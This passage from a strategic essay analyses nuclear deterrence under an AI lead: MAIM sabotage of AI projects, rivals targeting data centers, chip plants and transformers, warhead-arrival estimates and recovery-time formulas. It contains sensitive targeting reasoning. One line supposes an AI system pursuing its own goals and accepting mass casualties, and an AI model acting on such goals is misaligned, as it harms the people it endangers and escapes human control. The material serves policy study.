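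Winter-Levy and Lalwani think all three are very hard even with advanced AI, because the attacker needs near certainty and can't rehearse. They argue that a richer and more advanced rival can impose only so much on a state as long as that state keeps a secure second strike. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about. Confrontations between nuclear powers depend less on wealth or numbers of weapons than on which side is willing to run the greater risk.

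Goldstein and Salib (2025) similarly conclude in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the country that builds it first will not "rule the world." That country might win proxy wars, since nuclear powers do not normally threaten nuclear attack over them, but the loser of the AI race could still defend its own territory.

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, is less confident that deterrence will last. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten. Missile defense has been uneconomical because an interceptor costs more than the missile it stops. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. If AI lowered the leader's price to $100,000 while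 its rival still paid $1 million per missile, the leader could afford to keep adding interceptors.

According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile, because most would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. At Pimpale's hypothetical price, they would cost $160 million. The same interceptors could be used against missiles from other places, but a rival could fire many at once from a small area.

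*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these views, arguing that nuclear arsenals mainly buy time. China could use that time well because it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its nuclear forces. Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that Russia's economy and conventional forces would become obsolete, leaving the country vulnerable to political collapse without a military defeat, much as the Soviet Union was.

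Unlike all of these, recovery-based damage limitation would reduce the lasting harm from the rival's missiles even though they survived and reached their targets. The size of the oceans and the low cost of decoys, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite as obstacles to a disarming strike, are therefore not objections to this approach.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy described an older dispute over damage limitation, which has long been US policy. Most academics, Winter-Levy said, think destroying 90 percent of an enemy's weapons achieves little, because the other 10 percent would still be devastating. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Someone who accepts that reply could also think losing industry for two years is very different from losing it for twenty. Winter-Levy said that how much reduction is meaningful is a political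 question that technology can't settle.

Fast rebuilding could also make an imperfect missile defense more useful, since the country would recover sooner from whatever got through. The leading country might gain from this without fighting if rivals believed it no longer feared their weapons much.

### The objection from lives lost

Fast rebuilding does nothing for the people an attack kills. A rough formula for the cost of retaliation, as the leader's government sees it, is

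C = p × (H + E),

where *p* is the share of the retaliation that gets through, *H* is the weight the government gives to deaths and injuries, and *E* is the weight it gives to economic damage. Missile defense and attacks on enemy weapons lower *p*, which reduces both kinds of harm. Fast rebuilding lowers only *E*.

If economic damage makes up half of the total harm from retaliation and fast rebuilding removes 90 percent of that damage, the total falls by 45 percent. If economic damage makes up only a tenth, the total falls by 9 percent, which would hardly change a decision about nuclear war.

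North Korea's case suggests that economic damage may play only a small part in deterrence. If its missiles destroyed 5 percent of US output, the US economy would return to its old level in about two and a half years at 2 percent growth. If the prospect of quick economic recovery freed a country from deterrence, North Korea's weapons would not restrain the United States much. They do seem to restrain it, presumably because they threaten people in American and South Korean cities.

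Replying to the comment about backups, the *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* author argued that a state that cares about its civilians is easy to threaten, so it would need overwhelming superiority before it dared to attack. In this view, a democratic United States would not try to overpower China unless almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. An authoritarian government might accept more losses for long-term security, and an AI system pursuing its own goals might accept even more.

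In the same reply, the writer warned that once machines do the work, a government has one less practical reason to protect its people, and that leaders who are safe themselves may become more willing to put everyone else at risk. The writer worried less about a deliberate nuclear war than about reckless bargaining and seizures of resources that could start one by accident.

Automated industry might also reduce deaths, because robots could dig shelters. Sheltering hundreds of millions of people would be a larger civil defense program than any country has attempted. Even after decades of work, Soviet shelters could hold only a small part of the urban population. The program would take time even with robots, and rivals would notice it. Survivors would also need food for as long as farms were contaminated or short of sunlight.

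Goldstein and Salib suggest a threat that would exploit that last weakness. A weaker state could hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote part of its own territory and threaten to detonate it to cause a nuclear winter, a severe cooling of the climate. The state would not need missiles or a target list. But most predictions of nuclear winter depend on smoke from burning cities, and explosions in a remote place might not produce enough smoke.

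The value of retargeting depends on how much the leader's government cares about deaths. If it cares a lot, rivals can deter it by threatening cities, and fast rebuilding makes little difference. If it cares very little, or has sheltered most of its people, rivals may be left with mainly its industry and AI systems to threaten.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the American writers Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have already proposed threatening AI sites, though for a different purpose. They warn that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

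Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder begins with spying and moves to covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often. It then rises to open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, followed by physical attacks on the same sites. The highest step includes attacks on many data centers at once and threats against non-AI targets. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, since cyberattacks are easier and less likely to start a war. They present MAIM as an addition to nuclear deterrence.

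A threat to stop a project before a war is very different from a plan to slow a country's rebuilding after one.

| | MAIM | Retaliation against rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the leader has a decisive advantage | After the leader has attacked |
| Purpose | Stop or delay one AI project | Keep the whole economy from recovering |
| Main targets | The data centers training the most advanced AI | Power supply, chip plants, robot factories and any data center able to run them |
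| Likely means | Mostly cyberattack and sabotage | Nuclear weapons |

Under MAIM, rivals have reason to leave ordinary data centers alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs services for customers. A country trying to prevent recovery would have no such reason to spare these sites, since their computers could control robots and help design new factories.

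Pimpale warns that attacks on AI projects work only if they come early, because a leader far enough ahead will already have trained the AI systems it needs. But those systems still need chips and electricity to run, and factories to make things. A late attack could therefore still slow the leader's rebuilding, even if it failed to take away the leader's knowledge.

Whether anyone would carry out MAIM is uncertain. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney estimates the odds using China and the United States as an example. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The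 chance of all three is about 25 percent.

The numbers are one researcher's judgments about peacetime attacks. Delaney thinks the strategic case for such attacks is strong, but that China might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to start them. China might also fear American retaliation that could lead to nuclear war. Both obstacles would matter much less if the United States had already struck China with nuclear weapons. Someone could therefore think MAIM unlikely and still expect China to target AI sites in a nuclear war.

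Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state about to fall under a rival's domination would have very strong incentives for sabotage or even missile strikes. They give this as one reason a country that races ahead may not keep its lead.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* explains the problem with an idea from the political scientist James Fearon. Both countries would be better off if the leader promised to share power and the weaker country did not attack. But once the leader is far enough ahead, nobody can punish it for breaking its promise, so the weaker country may fight while it still can. The whole purpose of such a war would be to slow the leader's growth, and AI and industrial sites would probably be among the first targets.

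### Why rivals might aim at AI sites

The history of US targeting suggests how rivals could respond to recovery-based damage limitation. If a country is hard to deter because it can rebuild quickly, its rivals can target what it needs to do so. Pimpale similarly predicts that governments will have incentives to "target the AI and semiconductor bases that underpin their adversaries" if they think AI is weakening their nuclear deterrents. But he is concerned with the leader's ability to produce weapons that could disarm its rivals, not its recovery after a war.

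Rivals might target these sites even if they never thought about recovery. A large data center used to analyze satellite images, fly drones and run an arms plant could fall into several of the military categories in Carter's 1980 directive. Russian and Chinese military writers also list command posts and economic facilities as targets. Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in 2026 because of their supposed military work.

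Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI chips to also become a main source of economic power, since a country with more of them could run more automated workers. Cold War planners had to decide whether to attack the army, the government or the economy. In a country that leads in AI, the same buildings and power lines might serve all three, so one set of warheads could do damage that used to require several.

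Changing targets is also faster than building new weapons. According to Danilevich, Soviet missile crews could switch between prepared sets of targets within minutes by the mid-1970s. Planners would first have to find the new sites and work out aim points, but they could do this in peacetime. Data centers, chip plants and power stations cannot move, and a government preparing for MAIM would already have collected much of the information needed to target them.

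Rivals would probably have enough warning to target an AI leader's means of rebuilding. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said that other states might not notice if a leader suddenly got better at analyzing intelligence, but they would see large physical changes such as new missile defenses. They should also notice robot factories spreading across a country. He added that many countermeasures require no advanced technology. A state decades behind in AI can still target a chip plant.

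The leader could respond by burying or dispersing the sites. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that protecting a leading AI project this way could cost several hundred billion dollars. Those figures are for today's construction industry, and the cost might fall a great deal once robots did the digging. The leader could also make each important part in many places, at some loss of efficiency. Retargeting would therefore work best in the early years, before the leader had reorganized its economy to withstand an attack.

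### Why rivals might keep their existing targets

Shifting a warhead's aim from a city to a power station in the desert raises *E* in the earlier formula but lowers *H*. If the leader's government cares mainly about deaths, this weakens the total threat. Brzezinski and Vance made a similar judgment about the Soviet Union in 1979.

Choosing between industry and people as targets is easier where industry is near cities, because one warhead can threaten both. But Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large data centers in remote areas, so that an attack on an AI project would not endanger cities. If an AI leader follows that advice, a rival would need separate warheads to threaten its data centers and its people.

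Few countries have many warheads to spare. A country with a small arsenal would probably keep aiming at cities, as Britain and France mostly did in the Cold War. Russia, however, could add AI sites to its target list without removing many other targets.

A rival could also build more weapons. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, points out that the world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War and could now afford far more because economies have grown. He cites a total cost of $50 million to $100 million per intercontinental missile. A thousand more would cost $50 billion to $100 billion, when the United States was spending over $700 billion a year on its military.

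A large power can afford that, but it may not be enough against an economy that keeps doubling. If the number of important sites doubled every year, a rival would have to double its arsenal every year to keep targeting the same share. A country with an ordinary economy could do that only briefly. It would have to find a few sites on which the others depended, or attack before there were too many to target.

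Strikes on AI sites could also look like the start of an attempt to disarm the leader. If computers at those sites also process warnings of missile attack or carry orders to nuclear forces, losing them might lead the government to fire its remaining weapons at once. In 1979, David Aaron raised a similar objection to attacking Soviet command posts. Generous, Cook and Pruet, writing from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, say in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that a gap in AI capabilities could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure. They leave open how much such strikes would escalate a conflict, and whether AI companies and scientists would be legal targets if their work supported the fighting.

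This objection is strongest in a crisis or a limited war, when the leader still has a large force and a reason to hold back. After a full-scale nuclear attack, the victim would have little left to lose by provoking the attacker. In a war between these extremes, a rival could withhold attacks on AI sites, as Harold Brown proposed to do with general Soviet industry. Leaving the sites intact but under threat would give the leader a reason to stop. Nixon's government tried to keep its whole policy secret, but a rival that wanted to deter the leader could not do the same, because the leader would have to know about the threat.

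Rivals may also not know which sites matter. US planners had this problem in the 1970s, even for economies with decades of production statistics. An automated economy would be new, and its owners might reorganize it every few months. Satellite photographs of a data center would not show whether it ran a chip plant or a film service, and the software could move to another site before a missile arrived.

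A planner could avoid some of these problems by targeting equipment that every site needs instead of the software. Power stations and the largest chip plants are hard to hide. But an AI leader's electricity might come from a few giant plants, which would make the supply as concentrated as American oil refining was in the 1980s, or from solar panels beside each factory, which would make it as scattered as American power plants were in the 1970s.

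A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere would require even less knowledge. It creates an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage power grids and electronics over a very wide area. Delaney ranks such an attack as the most severe and least likely of the things China might do to stop American AI development, and writes that a small number of explosions might set that development back by years. This would suit a country with few warheads and a poor understanding of the leader's economy, but shielded equipment and spare transformers might reduce the damage considerably. A pulse would also disrupt military communications across the continent, so it would be one of the easiest attacks on AI infrastructure to mistake for the start of a disarming strike.

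## How much delay such an attack could buy: a worked calculation

A rival willing to risk escalation would still want to know how much time it could gain by attacking the leader's industry. A first estimate comes from the doubling-time formula, T = D × log₂(1 / s), where *T* is the delay, *D* is the doubling time of the leader's industrial capacity, and *s* is the share of that capacity that survives.

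The table compares an ordinary economy, which doubles every 15 years, with two faster ones. The results are only an illustration, since no large economy has doubled its whole output in a year.

| Capacity surviving | Doublings needed | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every 5 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.7 | 26 years | 9 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 percent | 5.1 | 76 years | 25 years | 5.1 years |
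| 0.3 percent | 8.4 | 126 years | 42 years | 8.4 years |

Each row leaves a tenth as much capacity as the one above it, so recovery takes about 3.3 more doublings. That adds 50 years for the ordinary economy but only a little over three for the fastest one, even though the attacker would have to destroy nine-tenths of what survived the lighter attack. To delay the fastest economy's recovery by 26 years through destruction alone, an attack would have to leave only one part in 67 million of its capacity.

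Slowing growth has a much larger effect. If an attack leaves 30 percent of capacity but lengthens the doubling time from one year to five, recovery takes nine years. That is slightly longer than if the attack had destroyed 99.7 percent of capacity and left the growth rate unchanged.

An attack might also stop growth for a while by removing something the survivors cannot quickly replace, as in the bottleneck models of the 1970s and 1980s. If growth restarts only after a stall of *L* years, then

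T = L + D × log₂(1 / s).

A stall of a given length increases recovery time proportionally more in a faster-growing economy. With 30 percent of capacity surviving, a three-year stall lengthens the ordinary economy's recovery from 26 years to 29, but nearly triples the fastest economy's, from 1.7 years to 4.7.

### What could keep growth from restarting

In 2026, AI computing was growing far faster than the industries that supply it with buildings and power. *AI data centers*, a collection of data and reports from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 86 sites around the world held 44 percent of AI computing capacity in September. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centers of all kinds in the United States alone, so AI computing is much more concentrated than data centers in general. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024,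 which suggests that commercial growth is not spreading the industry out.

Losing those 86 sites might not cause a long shortage of chips. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity kept growing at a rate between these two, undamaged chip plants could replace the lost 44 percent in four or five months. The growth formula gives six to eight months because it ties new capacity to the surviving data centers rather than to the chip plants.

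The buildings would take longer. Epoch AI reports that the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. Its earlier analysis, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, estimates one to two years for a large data center and two to three for a very large one or a power plant. New chips might therefore sit in warehouses for a year or more unless the leader could install them in other buildings with enough electricity.

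Electricity supply depends on large transformers, which raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for users. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, put the wait for a new one at two to four years, up from months in 2020. The International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* found waits of up to four years, twice as long as in 2021.

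Waits can double that quickly only if much of the time is spent in a queue. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a 2025 survey in which large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and those for power stations 144 weeks. It also quotes a broker who could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings, though a broker has an interest in sounding quick. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lead times of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest, but these include any time in the queue. If the broker is right, an order that skipped the queue might take about a year.

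Gas turbines show the same pattern. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute writes in *5-year waits and rising costs* that large ones take more than five years from order to delivery, and smaller ones 18 to 36 months. A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global that yearly demand for gas-fired capacity had passed 100 gigawatts, more than triple the average in the decade before the pandemic. A government rebuilding after a war could move its own orders to the front of the queue.

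Skipping the queue works only if the factories survive and the number of orders is manageable. A nuclear attack could destroy hundreds of transformers and some of the plants that make them. E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* reports that imports supply 80 percent of the large units that US power plants and transmission lines need. This dependence would help the United States recover if the foreign plants were intact, their owners were willing to sell, and ships could unload.

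Chip plants are harder to replace. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A new plant takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, which attributes the difference to permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction. A study of 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020, cited by the market research firm TrendForce, found that they took an average of 682 days to go from groundbreaking to production, and 736 days in the United States. Since the American average is only 54 days longer when counted from groundbreaking, a wartime government that waived permits might build a plant in about two years. The plant would still need specialized machines that only a few companies make.

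Losing some parts of chipmaking would limit recovery more than losing others. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. A country that lost half its logic production could keep making AI chips by diverting what remained from phones and laptops. Losing half the packaging would cut the supply of AI chips by nearly half, because other products use too little of it to make up the loss.

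Robots would probably be easier to replace. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that building a robot factory takes six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision gears. Their current supply would limit the world to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. Gear makers need neither clean rooms nor machines as precise as a chip plant's.

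In the same study's wartime cases, U.S. tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year after the country mobilized for the Second World War, doubling in under six months. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. Rubber is the better guide to replacing an industry that is gone, because tank production grew from existing factories, though American factories were undamaged in both cases.

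### Why today's lead times may not apply

An economy that doubles every year could have short or long lead times. Robots working around the clock might build a power plant in a few months, and then the stall after an attack would also last only months. Or the leader might still need two years for each plant and keep growing by starting plants early. To double its capacity every year, it would then need plants under construction with three times the capacity of its working ones.

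If those unfinished plants and the means to complete them survived, enough would open in the first year to replace every working plant. If the attack destroyed the unfinished plants too, the leader would have to wait two years for the first new plant. Two attacks that destroyed the same amount of working capacity could therefore cause very different delays, but the measures of damage in Cold War plans would not have shown this.

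Some steps are hard to speed up. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an online essay, points out that concrete must cure, equipment must run for a time before anyone can rely on it, and production wafers must go through thousands of steps before engineers can find out what went wrong. Better AI could reduce the number of trials but would still have to wait for each result. This argument is convincing for a new kind of chip plant but weaker for rebuilding one whose settings survive in a backup.

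At the fast end of the range, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for industry that doubles every week and the natural resources that might limit it. At that pace, recovery would take 12 days after a 70 percent loss and less than nine weeks after a 99.7 percent loss. Almost all the delay would then come from whatever the leader could not make at that speed.

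### How many warheads might arrive

The damage also depends on how many of the rival's warheads reach the leader's territory. A simple estimate multiplies the rival's stockpile by the share that survives a first strike, the share that works, and the share that gets past missile defenses:

A = N × v × r × q.

For this illustration, the United States is the leader, and Russia or China retaliates after an American first strike. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile, of which about 2,606 are for long-range forces, including 810 in storage. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the Chinese total at about 620. The accompanying table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, lists 481 of these for intercontinental and submarine missiles. The calculation uses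 2,606 and 481 because most of the other warheads are for shorter-range weapons.

Governments do not publish the three shares, so the ranges below are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian share surviving a first strike | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chinese share surviving a first strike | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Share that works | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Share getting past defenses | 10% | 60% | 95% |
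| **Russian warheads arriving** | about 20 | about 375 | about 1,340 |
| **Chinese warheads arriving** | about 2 | about 60 | about 250 |

Russia's land and sea missiles carry about 1,596 warheads, or 61 percent of its long-range total, and could launch within minutes. The high Russian case therefore means firing nearly all of them before the American warheads land. China keeps almost all its warheads apart from their launchers. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) counts only about 34 as deployed, 7 percent of the 481, so the low Chinese case could follow a surprise attack. The high case would require enough warning for China to arm its missiles and protect them.

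Reliability is also uncertain. Russian weapons have performed much worse in Ukraine than experts expected, and Kristensen and colleagues think some of the causes might affect Russia's nuclear forces too.

The share of warheads that gets past defenses depends on how many are incoming. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success, according to Pimpale's essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. If it fired one at each of 44 incoming warheads, it would stop about 24 on average. That is a quarter of the 96 working Chinese warheads in the middle case and under 2 percent of the 1,400 or so Russian ones in the high case. With current defenses, the middle estimates of warheads getting through would rise to about 70 Chinese and 600 Russian.

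In the low Chinese case, only about 17 working warheads would survive the first strike. With its existing defenses, the United States could fire two or three interceptors at each warhead, and only about two warheads would get through if the interceptors failed independently and decoys did not fool them. The United States would need far better defenses in the low Russian case. Pimpale thinks a country with a large enough lead in AI might build the whole system for a disarming strike, including perhaps 100,000 interceptors in orbit, in two to five years.

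Suppose the leader's essential capacity is spread evenly over 500 sites and each arriving warhead disables one. This favors the attacker, because it assumes that no warheads are used on cities or military forces. Under the middle Russian estimate, 25 percent of capacity would survive, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in two years, plus any stall. Under the middle Chinese estimate, about 88 percent would survive, and recovery would take about two months. In the high Russian case, arriving warheads would outnumber the sites, so the leader would have to rebuild from whatever it had kept elsewhere.

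The number of sites would matter more each year. With 1,000 equal sites, the middle Russian attack would leave about 63 percent of capacity and recovery would take eight months, but with 2,000 sites recovery would take less than four months. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That implies its arsenal is doubling about every six years, far too slowly to keep up with sites that doubled every year.

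### Attacking again during recovery

A rival could also hold some warheads back, as the United States planned to do with its secure reserve force. If the rival halves the leader's capacity once every doubling time, each attack cancels the growth since the last one and the economy stays level. More frequent attacks could be smaller. If the economy doubles every year, destroying 29 percent of capacity every six months would have the same effect.

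Suppose a first attack leaves 30 percent of the leader's capacity, the rival has 200 usable warheads in reserve, and halving what the leader has rebuilt takes 50 warheads each time. The rival could then attack four more times. If the leader's economy doubles every 15 years, those attacks would hold output down for 60 years, and full recovery would take 86 years from the first attack. If it doubles every year, they would hold output down for four years, and full recovery would take less than six.

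The 60-year case is unrealistic, since few weapons or governments would last that long without renewal. The four-year case is demanding but much closer to what a government can plan for. The rival would need communications, reconnaissance and some protection for its remaining weapons throughout those four years.

Under the formula, halving capacity delays the leader by one doubling time, whether it happens on the first day or three years later. Waiting lets the attacker see what the survivors are repairing, but it also gives the leader time to hunt for the reserve, improve its defenses and rebuild in smaller units. If each round took twice as many warheads as the last, the first two would use 150 of the 200, leaving too few for a third.

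### What the leader could do beforehand

Different preparations by the leader would change different numbers in the calculation. The next table starts from the middle Russian estimate, 500 equal sites, a three-year stall and output that doubles every year. With these values, recovery takes five years, and the stall accounts for three of them.

| Preparation | What changes | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
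| None | | 5 years |
| Store spare equipment | Stall falls from three years to one | 3 years |
| Spread capacity over 1,000 sites | Surviving share rises from 25 to 63 percent | 3.7 years |
| Harden sites so that half the arriving warheads fail to disable one | Surviving share rises from 25 to 63 percent | 3.7 years |
| Improve missile defense | Share getting through falls from 60 to 30 percent | 3.7 years |
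| Secure the use of capacity abroad equal to a quarter of that at home | Usable share rises from 25 to 50 percent | 4 years |
| Spares, more sites and better missile defense together | Stall falls to one year and surviving share rises to 81 percent | 1.3 years |

Spares help most in this example because most of the delay comes from the stall. They would have to cover everything that could stop production, and the attacker must not be able to destroy them too. Transformers would keep their value in a warehouse for years, but AI chips would not, because the computing power of new chip sales doubles about every nine months. If that growth continued, three months' worth of chip sales stored in 2026 would provide only as much computing power as about six days' worth of sales in 2029.

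Spreading capacity across sites also loses some efficiency, which is part of the reason the largest data centers put so many chips in one place. Still, Noble reports that a growing share of new AI data centers consists of modules of 20 to 40 megawatts, which a company can add over time. But if the modules are all on the same campus, they do little to protect capacity from a nuclear weapon.

The example of capacity abroad roughly matches the position of the United States in computing. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The remaining 18 percent equals a quarter of the American share. Much of it is in countries that have their own uses for it, and a government that stayed out of the war might be reluctant to help the side that had started it. Moving existing capacity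 abroad would also help less than building new capacity there, because in the example 375 warheads would still disable 375 sites unless fewer than that remained at home.

### When the attack would cancel the benefit

After a 70 percent loss, an economy that doubles every year recovers about 24 years sooner than one that doubles every 15 years. The next table shows how much of that 24-year advantage an attack on the means of rebuilding would remove.

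| Assumption, with 30 percent of capacity surviving | Recovery time | Effect on the 24-year advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Growth returns to a doubling every 15 years | 26 years | Cancels it |
| Growth stops for ten years, then resumes at full speed | 11.7 years | Removes about two-fifths |
| Growth stops for three years, then resumes at full speed | 4.7 years | Removes about an eighth |
| Spares and backups let growth resume within two months | Under 2 years | Almost none |

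Cancelling the advantage would require the leader to lose its automated economy for a generation. That might happen if it could no longer make chips, its remaining computers and robots wore out, and no other country would supply it. But people would still know that such an economy was possible and roughly how it worked, so a return to doubling every 15 years seems unlikely to last. A delay of several years is much more plausible, at least if the leader has few essential sites and few spares. The attack would largely fail if only a few dozen warheads arrived, or if the leader's capacity was spread over thousands of sites that could work independently.

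The result is different if the leader cares mainly about its rank. Suppose a country that stayed out of the war also doubles its output every year, so that it grows eightfold during the leader's three-year stall. If the leader kept 30 percent of its industry, the ratio of its output to the other country's would be less than 4 percent of what it was before the war. A leader whose economy had been ten times as large as the other country's would restart at less than half its size. A leader that had produced 99 percent of the two countries' combined output would still be almost four times as large.
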